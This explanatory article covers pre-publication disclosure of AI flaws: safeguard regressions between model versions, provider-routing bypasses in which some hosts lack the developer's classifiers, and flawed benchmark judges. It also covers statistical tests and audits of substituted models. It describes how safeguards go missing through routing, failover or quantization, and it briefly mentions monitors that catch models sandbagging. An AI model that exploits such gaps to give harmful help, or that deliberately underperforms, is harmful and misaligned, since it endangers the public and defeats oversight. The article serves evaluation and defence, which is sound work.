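# Disclosing AI safeguard regressions, provider-routing bypasses and benchmark judge flaws before publication

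## What is pre-publication disclosure, and why do AI findings fit it poorly?

Pre-publication disclosure means privately telling the people who can fix a flaw about it, some time before describing it in public. Software security researchers have done this for decades, usually under the name coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and people who test AI systems have begun to adopt it. Their findings do not always resemble software bugs. Three invented cases illustrate the range of findings.

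A developer releases a new version of its chat model. An evaluator sends the old and new versions the same 500 requests for help with serious crimes. The old version refuses 490 of them and the new one refuses 455. The refusals come from a safeguard, which is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a classifier that screens requests and answers. A measurable drop in refusals like this one is a safeguard regression. It endangers anyone a misuser might hurt, and the developer can repair it by retraining the model, adding a classifier or restoring the old version. The evaluator used plain requests. If she had needed special prompting to get past the refusals, her technique would be a jailbreak.

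In another case, a small company builds an app on a well-known model and buys access through a router, a service that chooses which host answers each request. A host is any company that runs the model, including its developer. The developer blocks questions about weapons with a classifier on its own service, but one of the cheaper hosts never installed one. A question that the developer's service would block therefore gets a full answer whenever the router picks that host. This is a provider-routing bypass. Like the regression, it endangers the public, and it also puts the app's makers at risk because they believe the safeguard is on. It isn't clear who should fix it, since the host could install a classifier, the router could use other hosts, or the developer could require hosts to use a classifier in its terms.

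Finally, a graduate student notices that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, gives full marks to answers that leave the task undone. This is a judge vulnerability, a flaw in the judge (the program or language model that scores the answers). It involves no break-in, but it harms those who rely on the scores, including companies choosing a model, researchers comparing methods and, if the benchmark measures safety, users of a model wrongly scored as safe. The benchmark's maintainers can correct the judge, but published scores stay wrong until someone runs the tests again.

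All three finders have found a flaw, which is the broadest of these terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses the term for any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A disclosure hold is when a finder tells those who can repair the flaw but does not yet publish it, or leaves out the dangerous part. The finder alone decides on a hold, whereas an embargo is a period of silence that the finder and the recipients agree on. A coordinator is a third party that passes the report to everyone affected and helps to time publication.

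### From secrecy to a private report with a time limit

The best-known coordinator grew out of the response to the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that crippled much of the early internet on 2 November 1988. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, led the response over 72 hours, according to Communications of the ACM, and on 14 November the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was set up at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) announced it as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities, reasoning that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in house. Its coordination centre, CERT/CC, still handles vulnerability reports.

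Secrecy was the custom at the time. Schneier (2001), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, describes how finders reported a vulnerability to CERT, which verified it, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. A vendor that did nothing therefore faced no publicity. Some vendors threatened the researchers instead, and many vulnerabilities stayed open for years. Schneier took a side in this dispute, but CERT came to accept much of his argument. When it changed its policy in 2000, it explained that without responsible disclosure, finders often felt they had to go public to make the vendor act (Route Fifty, 2000).

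The full-disclosure movement, which used mailing lists such as Bugtraq, advocated publishing all the details of a flaw immediately. Its advocates argued that whoever finds a flaw is seldom the only one to find it. They also held that users are better off knowing about a hole they cannot yet patch than being exposed without knowing it (USENIX, 1999). The security expert Marcus Ranum objected that the practice was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", people who attack with tools that others wrote (ZDNet UK, *CERT to disclose software flaws*).

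The camps disagreed about whether attackers already knew of the flaw and whether the vendor would act without pressure. Schneier's "window of exposure" plots the danger from a vulnerability over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability, jumps when someone writes a tool that exploits it, and falls after the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, because many users do not install patches. Both camps wanted to minimize the area under this curve, but they disagreed about how to do it.

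The compromise was a private report with a time limit. CERT's new policy gave vendors a fixed period before publication, which was 45 days at the time. Schneier approved of the deadline but disliked CERT's early notice to paying subscribers, because an inner circle with advance knowledge creates its own problems.

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) was an attempt to turn the practice into a written standard. It was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft covered a vulnerability's introduction into a product, its discovery and the notice to the vendor. The vendor then reproduces the problem, diagnoses it and develops a fix, and other parties test the fix. Public release comes only after that, followed by further analysis if anyone needs it. Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft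 within the year. Christey (2002) explained in a reply on the IETF mailing list that many in the IETF's security advisory group doubted that it should adopt "human practices" at all.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish two formal standards on handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO/IEC, 2018) covers how a vendor receives reports and later informs users of the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers the steps in between, when the vendor investigates the report and repairs the product. Both standards address vendors, not independent evaluators. That may change, because the working draft that ISO/IEC list as the successor to 30111 has a wider title, "Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes", and would apply to anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities.

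### Four differences between AI flaws and software bugs

This process assumes that a product is either vulnerable or not. Christey and Wysopal expected a reporter to make a reasonable effort to confirm that the steps leading to the exploitable state were repeatable, and treated intermittent problems as an exception. In AI, intermittent problems are normal, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that such models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Everyone expects them to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get past the filter may force its makers to change how they work. But there are also outputs that a developer cannot tolerate even once.

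Calling a model "vulnerable" or "fixed" is therefore a claim about how often it fails. In the invented regression, the old model failed on 10 of 500 requests, or 2%. If attempts are independent, someone who sends it fifty such requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and could in good faith report the better of the two versions as broken. Testing a fix has the same problem. A jailbreak that still works 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing fifty times in a row, so a developer who sees fifty refusals in a row has weak grounds for closing the report.

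A software bug usually belongs to one product, but a technique that works on one developer's AI model often works on others too. Ruth Appel, who studies flaw reporting at Stanford, told Stanford HAI in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that systems with similar training data or architectures can share a flaw. If the finder privately notifies only one company and publishes after it patches, readers get a working attack on the other affected models. Notifying every affected company recreates Schneier's inner circle, and each company added increases the risk of a leak.

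CERT/CC faced an extreme form of the problem when it dealt with a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. In *Why We Wrote This Guide*, CERT/CC asks whom it should have coordinated with, since the algorithm's inventors had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

Hosted models raise a different problem, because the developer can change them at any time without telling anyone. One advantage is that, as CERT/CC observe, providers of online services can often deliver a fix to most customers quickly, whereas software on people's own machines stays unpatched until its users install the update. But users generally cannot see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues note, and nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. An evaluator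 who waits through an embargo may therefore find that the evidence has gone, leaving no way to settle a dispute over whether the flaw existed. Cattell and colleagues want the data behind an accepted report preserved and the test repeated at intervals, since a later version can bring the problem back.

Released weights pose the opposite problem. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and keep a copy. Releasing a corrected version doesn't fix the copies people already have. The closest parallel in CERT/CC's experience is an embedded device that needs new firmware or even physical replacement, which happens slowly, if at all. On Schneier's curve, the danger rises as usual, but the patch barely lowers it. An embargo can still give hosts time to put a classifier around the model and the developer time to improve its next release,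 but the flaw cannot be repaired everywhere before the embargo ends. Schneier favored publication, but he thought it wrong to publish vulnerabilities in critical systems when nobody can easily fix them and exploiting them would do serious harm. Some findings about released weights meet that description, though a modest drop in refusals probably does not.

### Proposals to disclose flaws as well as vulnerabilities

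Cattell and colleagues would keep the outline of coordinated disclosure but change the test for reports. They define a flaw more narrowly than the FLARE-AI proposal does, as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope declared in the developer's extended model card. This public document states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the developer does not plan to fix. A reporter submits sample inputs along with the outputs that the model should not have given. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance if the samples are unrepresentative. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the vendor's confidential data before ruling.

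The panel addresses a weakness of the older system, in which a rejected reporter could only go public and hope for support. The panel matters more for AI because often only the vendor has enough data to say how frequent a failure is. Relying on the card is harder to defend, because the vendor writes the document it is judged by, and a vendor that promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues find the card for Mistral, a base model that other developers build on, too sparse for the process to work. They would widen a model's declared scope over time to include its common uses, which helps with unforeseen uses but less with safeguards. If a new version refuses less than the old one and the vendor also promises less in its card, the regression may not count as a flaw.

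*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, argues that developers cannot find every flaw themselves, yet outsiders who find one lack legal protection and have no system for sharing the news. Many report nothing, or tell one developer but not the other firms affected, according to Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Shayne Longpre, a lead author of the original paper, told Stanford HAI that flaws either go to the developer in a discreet email and disappear or end up on social media as a public shaming. Software security researchers faced much the same choice in the 1990s.

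The group asks for a standard report that states how often the bad output appears, a safe harbour (a promise not to pursue good-faith researchers) and rewards that extend beyond security bugs. Its most ambitious request is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would route each report to developers, hosts and others in the supply chain and decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret. The centre would take the problem of transferable flaws off the finder's hands, but it would also collect unrepaired attacks on many systems in one place. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that transferable flaws make it riskier to report before a repair. The case for the centre depends on whether it can keep a secret better than a researcher writing separately to a dozen companies. CERT/CC's experience is encouraging but doesn't prove that a centre for AI flaws could do so.

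### Routing and judge findings

Existing policies deal mainly with software bugs and, less consistently, with jailbreaks and other prompt-based attacks. Longpre and Appel found that developers who include AI in their bug bounties (rewards for reported bugs) often accept only security flaws. According to Cattell and colleagues, Microsoft's programme excludes prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input) unless they reach other users' privileged information. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting channels and sorted their scopes into vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents. They list no separate category for a safeguard that is present on one host but missing on another, or for a benchmark that awards false scores. Part of the reason may be that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the larger system around it, a habit that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar,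 Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises.

An evaluator has to reason by analogy for these findings. A routing bypass most resembles a faulty configuration in a product with several suppliers. Christey and Wysopal counted flaws introduced through installation or default settings as vulnerabilities, and the ISO/IEC standard on disclosure treats coordination as especially important where several vendors are involved. Cattell and colleagues separate the card for a model from the card for a whole system. A language model's card may list hate speech as a possible output, while the system's card includes a promise that a filter blocks it. A host that runs the model without the filter breaks that promise, though the model's card remains accurate, and the host may never have made the promise itself. The evaluator therefore has to establish who promised the safeguard to whom before asking for a repair.

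A judge vulnerability is closer to an ordinary bug in a small software project. An evaluator can report it to a maintainer, and if the judge is a conventional program, anyone can reproduce the failure. If the judge is a language model, the failure has to be reported as a rate. The official catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers flaws that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and a false score is at most a loss of integrity. The analogy is also weaker when it comes to who might exploit the flaw. The developers whose models the benchmark ranks are best placed to profit from it, and they are the same companies an evaluator would notify first about almost any other AI flaw.

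## How can an evaluator show that a safeguard has regressed?

When OpenAI tried a set of known jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025, 87.8% of the answers were safe, compared with 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document that reports its tests of the model, some of the failures came from problems with the judge, which OpenAI calls a grader, while the rest appeared to be a true regression on requests for help with illicit activity. An outside evaluator who sees a similar drop has to work out, with less access, whether the safeguard has changed or only the measurement.

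### Running both versions on the same prompts

The evaluator should choose her prompts before she sees how either version answers them. If she collects requests that the new version has just failed to refuse and then tries them on the old one, the old version will tend to look safer even if the two are equally good, because she picked prompts on which the new one happened to fail. The bias can also run the other way and hide a regression. The fixed jailbreak set in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse on it than Astra.

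She then sends each prompt to both versions with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and the same settings. Reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers, is an easy setting to overlook. OpenAI ran the safety tests for *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card on that August's updates to ChatGPT, at the lowest effort and the capability tests at the highest. If she tested one version at low effort and the other at high effort, she couldn't tell whether a difference in the results came from the setting or the version.

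A version name can also refer to more than one model. After the August update, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new model in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the July model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Auto, which sent each query to whichever model suited it best. The evaluator should request a dated version wherever the developer offers one.

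The evaluator should test both versions over the same few hours, so that any change in the service affects both. Randomizing which version gets each prompt first also helps, because the account's risk status may change during the test. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the user is flagged as high-risk, and an account that sends hundreds of harmful requests may well be flagged. If the evaluator finished testing the old version before starting on the new one, the account might be flagged by then, making the new version look safer than it is.

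Finally, one judge scores all the answers in a single batch, without seeing which version produced them. Even experienced testers make set-up mistakes. OpenAI misconfigured a health benchmark evaluation of Astra and corrected the published scores 19 days after release.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 harmful requests to both versions. The old version complies with 6 of them and the new one with 24. Pairing the results by prompt gives this table:

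| | New version refuses | New version complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version refuses** | 274 | 20 |
| **Old version complies** | 2 | 4 |

The two versions behave alike on 278 prompts, so only the other 22 can help show which version is safer. If the versions were equally safe, each of those 22 prompts would be as likely to fail on the old version as on the new one, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability that 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 2.

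There are 2²², or 4,194,304, possible sequences of 22 tosses. One of them has no heads, 22 have one head and 231 have two, which makes 254. Doubling this number includes the sequences that are equally lopsided in the other direction:

p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 4,194,304 = 508 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.00012

If the versions were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,300 tries. Comparing only the totals, 6 against 24, would give a p-value of about 0.0007. Pairing gives a stronger result here because it removes differences in difficulty between prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the same test to compare versions.

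A report should give the size of the regression and its confidence interval as well as the p-value, since even a trivial change can be statistically significant in a very large test. Here, the compliance rate rose from 2% to 8%, a difference of 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 9 points.

### Why a person should read the 22 transcripts

The calculation assumes that the judge scored every answer correctly. In April 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor, where the score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes the low score to requests to translate disallowed content, and OpenAI's policies permit such translation. The safeguard had not regressed, but an evaluator could only have known that by reading the conversations.

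Reading individual cases can also confirm that a drop is real. In April 2026, OpenAI added an analysis to the GPT-5.2 card of how well a monitor could detect certain behaviours from the model's written reasoning. Detection declined substantially in two groups of tests. Staff read individual cases from the memory tests and concluded that a grading mismatch might explain much of the decline. In the sandbagging tests, which concern models that deliberately underperform, the monitor's misses appeared to be genuine.

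In the worked example, the evaluator reads both answers to each of the 22 prompts, ideally with the version labels hidden. If she decides that the judge wrongly marked harmless answers as failures in 11 of the 20 new failures, 9 remain against 2, and the p-value rises to 0.065, which most scientists would not call significant. She should also read a random sample of the other 278 pairs, because the judge may have missed harmful answers there.

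Automated scores are often published without this step. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* notes that its comparisons with the model's previous version come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

### False alarms and how to rule them out

An old version's published score is a risky baseline because the judge may have changed since. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.656 on nonviolent illicit behaviour in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, and 0.907 in the GPT-5.5 Instant card two months later. An update to the model might explain some of the difference, but OpenAI warned in August that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. An evaluator who no longer has the old version can rescore its saved answers with the same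 judge, and on the same day, as the new answers.

Even an unchanged judge can treat two versions differently if they refuse in different styles. A judge that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will count a safe answer without the phrase as compliance. It will also count an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful details as a refusal. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead used a five-point scale, from outright refusal through general, unusable information to complete instructions. Three language models scored each answer independently, and the study recorded how often they disagreed and when a model was judging its own answer. Owiredu-Ashley cautions that judges with safety training may score too conservatively and undercount successful attacks. An evaluator can check for judge errors by scoring a sample of each version's answers by hand, and the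 comparison is biased if the judge's error rate differs between versions.

Missing data can also make a model look safer than it is. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, the model that wrote the attacks declined to write one three times. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks and looked more resistant. Similarly, if the software comparing two versions recorded a timeout or server error as a refusal, one version would look safer. The evaluator should count these errors separately and resend the prompt to both versions.

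The McNemar test accounts for chance differences only if the prompts are independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, two requests could account for all 20 new failures. The evaluator should then count requests instead of wordings. Running the old version twice is also useful because it shows how many answers change between identical runs. The evaluator should decide separately how often to repeat dangerous prompts, because each run may produce more harmful text.

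Small tests have the opposite problem and can miss a real regression. OpenAI treated a fall in GPT-5.5 Instant's extremism score from 1.000 to 0.943 as statistically insignificant. The scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which the new model failed three and the old one none. The exact test gives p = 0.25 for that result. When the old version has no failures, the new one needs at least six before p drops below 0.05, so a non-significant result in a small category is inconclusive.

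Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. The GPT-5.5 Instant card covers eight categories of text. If nothing had changed and each category had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). A simple correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.006. The result in the worked example would easily meet this stricter threshold. An evaluator who finds a drop in one of many categories can also retest that category with new prompts.

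Comparisons that use jailbreaks are also complicated by attackers getting better. Xander Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, measures robustness by the time it takes to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he explains that his team needed about ten minutes to break one model, using a public attack it already knew, and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The time also varied between providers and within a single model, where it ranged from about five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If a new version takes less time to break than the old one did, the team may simply have improved or chosen an easier category of harm. The evaluator should try the same attacks on both versions and spend the same effort on each.

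A difference in hosts can also cause a drop, so the evaluator should run both versions on the developer's own service or, if that isn't possible, on the same host.

The developer may also have relaxed its policy on purpose, so an evaluator can check its usage policies, release notes and public statements. For example, OpenAI had considered allowing more sexual content for adults. But when GPT-5.3 Instant scored worse in that category, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model did not support adult content and that the company was still working out how to offer it, so a deliberate change is unlikely. An evaluator can also test harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If the new version answers more of those too, the developer has probably reduced refusals generally, perhaps to stop the model from turning away legitimate users. The resulting rise in harmful answers would still be a problem.

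### Is the fault in the model or somewhere else?

OpenAI runs most of the tests described here on the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT. An outside evaluator usually tests the served system, meaning everything that shapes the answers given under the model's name, so the two can get different results without either being wrong. If the model starts giving more bad answers, a classifier may catch them before they do harm in ChatGPT. A test of the model alone would also miss a broken classifier.

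The location of the fault matters because it determines who repairs it. A regression in the model needs more training. If the fault is in a classifier, the staff who run it can adjust its threshold. A product team can rewrite a system prompt or restore a setting much faster than anyone can retrain a model.

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by changing one layer at a time. She might run the comparison in the app and then through the developer's programming interface (API), where she can supply her own system prompt. If the drop appears only in the app, the app's system prompt or settings are likely causes. Account settings matter too, because OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. If the model's own refusals hold steady but the service blocks fewer answers with a standard notice, the classifier is the more likely cause. These are only clues, since the API may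 have classifiers of its own. The developer can confirm the cause from its logs, so the evaluator should report what she observed and present the cause as a guess.

Internal testing showed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text. The standard benchmark missed this problem, and the model's score for sexual content rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.927. OpenAI responded by adding safeguards to ChatGPT, but an app that reaches the same model through the API would not necessarily get them.

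### Documented regressions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's system cards record a series of declines between versions:

| Card | Old and new version | Test and change in score | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Harassment 0.815 to 0.747; hate 0.883 to 0.839; self-harm requests with images 0.976 to 0.936 | "Light regressions" on the text tests; improvements under way |
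| OpenAI, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant | Known jailbreaks 0.976 to 0.878 | Part grader error, part apparent regression |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | Sexual content 0.926 to 0.866; self-harm 0.923 to 0.895 | Extra safeguards in ChatGPT for sexual content; no increase in bad self-harm answers in live tests |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant | Gore 0.867 to 0.703; sexual content 0.857 to 0.806 | Both significant; extra safeguards for sexual content and for users believed to be under 18 |
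| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update), GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Gore 0.827 to 0.765; sexual content 0.970 to 0.914; self-harm in simulated conversations 0.967 to 0.901 | All significant; no increase in bad self-harm answers in live tests |

These scores do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations. The May and August results are the most reliable, since OpenAI reports them as statistically significant. The December result is harder to interpret. OpenAI had removed jailbreak prompts that all its models handled safely, yet the two older Instant models have the same scores as in the November card, where OpenAI mentions no such filtering. It is therefore unclear whether all three models faced the same prompts.

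OpenAI's reassurance about self-harm also needs some caution. In March and August it reported a decline in its prepared tests but no increase in bad answers in trials with live users. OpenAI had explained in November that such live measurements have wide error bars, because bad answers are very rare and the trials are fairly small. A live test could therefore easily miss a modest regression. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

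Some of the declines were short-lived. When OpenAI retested several versions for the August card, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.836 on sexual content and 0.604 on gore. An update later in May raised those scores to 0.989 and 0.797. The model kept its name, so two evaluators who tested "GPT-5.5 Instant" a few weeks apart could have correctly reached opposite conclusions.

Google has also reported regressions in its technical report, according to the AiNews.com article *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*. Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the safety of its answers to text and 9.6% worse on answers to images. The article links the decline to a tension between following instructions and enforcing policy, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also follow harmful ones.

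In all these cases the developer measured the decline itself. The closest thing to an outside finding is *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models. In its tests, GPT-5.2 produced sexual content that matched OpenAI's description of the problem, along with other outputs that Promptfoo considered too harmful to publish. However, Promptfoo cited OpenAI's scores for the comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant. Its results support the claim that the new model had a weakness, but to show a regression independently, an evaluator would need to run the same prompts on both versions.

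## How can a provider-routing bypass be told from ordinary variation between hosts?

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes an audit of the router OpenRouter. On 2 October, ten requests for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went out with no host specified. Billing records for four of them matched a host that was serving Google's Gemma 4 under Maverick's name. An evaluator who measured Maverick's refusals this way would have been testing a mixture of two companies' models. If she found fewer refusals than on another service, she couldn't tell whether a safeguard was missing, another model had answered or the hosts used different settings.

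### The path of a request

When a user types a question into an app, the app adds its system prompt and sends both to a router, which picks a host. The host may add its own instructions before it runs the model, and the answer returns along the same path. Every company on the path can add a safeguard. The app can screen questions and answers, the router can limit which hosts it uses, and the host can run classifiers.

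Refusal training changes the model's weights, so a host that downloads open weights gets the trained refusals but none of the safeguards the developer runs around the model. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study of four chatbots, distinguishes this trained safety from the filters a developer may put around its API and from the fuller set of safeguards around its consumer app, which can include hidden instructions and age checks.

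Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* that customers of these gateways, which include routers, cannot see how a request is routed, which model is selected or what settings are applied. A gateway may also silently drop part of a long conversation. If that part contains the app's safety instructions, the app loses a safeguard even though the model is unchanged.

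A model's name identifies the weights at best, not the rest of the system that serves them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting substituted models, lists choices that an honest host makes, usually without documenting them: the temperature (how random the answers are), penalties for repetition, default system prompts and the software that runs the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same open model also differ in speed and in how much text they accept. Parikh tested DeepSeek V4 Flash at 15 endpoints, where an endpoint is one host's offering of one model. The model reasoned before practically every answer at 11 endpoints, before none at three, and before 38% of answers at one.

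Some hosts add instructions that the customer never sees. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for these instructions by counting input tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. If a host reports more tokens than the customer's message should produce in the model's official format, the host has probably added text or changed the format. According to Parikh's summary, 44% of the 75 endpoints in that scan did not follow the official format.

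### Four routing cases

In the simplest case, as in the invented example of the app, a host runs open weights without the developer's classifiers. But the developer's service isn't always stricter. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues found that DeepSeek was 15.2% more likely, in relative terms, to give evasive or partial answers when run locally than through the API. That figure excludes flat refusals.

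Failover can remove a safeguard when a host is down or busy. OpenRouter spreads requests across hosts by default to keep the service available, according to documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models an economics exam. If the replacement host has no classifier, or the router switches to a less guarded model, the safeguard may be missing only during failover, and an evaluator who tests at another time won't notice.

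A host may also serve a different model, or a quantized version of the requested one, without telling the customer. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that either change saves the host money, though a host may also reroute requests just to relieve an overloaded model. They warn that quantization might accidentally affect safety. Many hosts on OpenRouter declare the precision they use, so customers who read the declaration at least know what precision to expect.

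Finally, the developer's own service may change which model answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Auto does this openly, but other cases are less visible. Steel and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 62% of runs against ChatGPT's API and 38% against its app. The API served GPT-5.3-chat, while the app mostly served the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5, so the researchers could not tell whether the app's extra protections or the different models explained the gap.

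No standard yet assigns responsibility for these cases. The table proposes a division based on what each company promised and what it controls.

| Case | Disclosed design choice if | Flaw if | Breach of contract if | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights without the developer's classifiers | The host states that it runs the model alone | Harmful requests get through that the developer's service would block | The licence or hosting agreement requires the classifiers | The host; the developer, through its terms for later releases; the router, by labelling or dropping the host |
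| Failover to a less guarded host or model | The customer chose the fallbacks, or the router documents them | The safeguard disappears during failover | The router promised a particular host or model | The router; the app's makers, by turning fallbacks off |
| Another model or a compressed one | The host declares the change | The replacement refuses less | The host sold one model and served another | The host; the router, by removing the endpoint |
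| The developer's own fallback | The developer announces it | The model that takes over refuses less | The contract guarantees a fixed version | The developer |

The columns overlap, because a choice that a host fully documents and that breaks no contract can still be a flaw if it lets people get dangerous help. The distinction mainly affects whether the evaluator asks for a repair, a clearer label or an explanation of a broken promise. She usually can't read the agreements that determine whether there was a breach, so she should not allege one in her report unless she has read the terms.

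### Audits of model substitution

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test that later audits often use. It compares a host's answers with answers from a reference copy of the weights. Two answers to the same prompt are similar to the extent that they have the same token in the same position. The distance between host and reference is then:

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the host's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

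Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers, but a reference answer and a host answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the two models were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, she concludes that the host's answers differ from the reference.

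With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. Gao and colleagues applied it in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed by more than a different model would have. The test cannot identify the cause, since a mistake in the host's settings also changes the answers.

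Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. On smaller models, its chance of detecting compression stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest host. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of compressed models from that of the originals, but these did no better than chance, so a host that passes such tests may still be running compressed weights.

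Parikh's method identifies models by their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Suppose Model A said "petrichor" in six of eight earlier trials and Model B never did. Parikh adds 0.1 to each count so that no answer has zero probability. A new "petrichor" then favours Model A by 6.1 to 0.1, or 61 to 1. With forty such answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

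In the OpenRouter audit, Parikh tested 96 endpoints covering 13 open models, fixing one host at a time. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions four times. Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was the false Maverick. Another, sold as Kimi K2.5, resembled the older Kimi K2. Other hosts' K2.5 also resembled K2 when Parikh turned reasoning off, so a setting probably explains the mismatch. The last two are unresolved. One is the developer's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2, which looked like a later release in two of three runs.

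Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. This comparison flagged 22 endpoints, 18 of which were still closest to the model they advertised. Nearly a fifth of the endpoints therefore differed from their peers while apparently serving the right model, though a few may have been flagged only because one of those peers was mismatched. An evaluator who treated every significant difference between hosts as a substitution would have been wrong about most of the 22.

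The problem is worse among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer them. Their definition excludes OpenRouter and other routers that disclose their routes. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test. At two of the resellers, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4, a small open model. Lin and colleagues also report undisclosed substitutions among the ten commercial gateways they measured.

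These failure rates measure different things. Gao and colleagues counted any detectable departure from the published weights, while Parikh asked which known model was nearest. Zhang and colleagues chose popular resellers in a market where most sellers do not disclose who they are.

### A matching model can still behave differently

Most of these audits look for a different model, but an evaluator of safeguards needs to know whether harmful requests get different answers. Zhang and colleagues tested for both. Fingerprints identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers. The equality test found no difference from Google's own service on competition mathematics, but it found a difference at all three resellers on harmful requests. An evaluator should therefore compare routes on the kind of request she is worried about.

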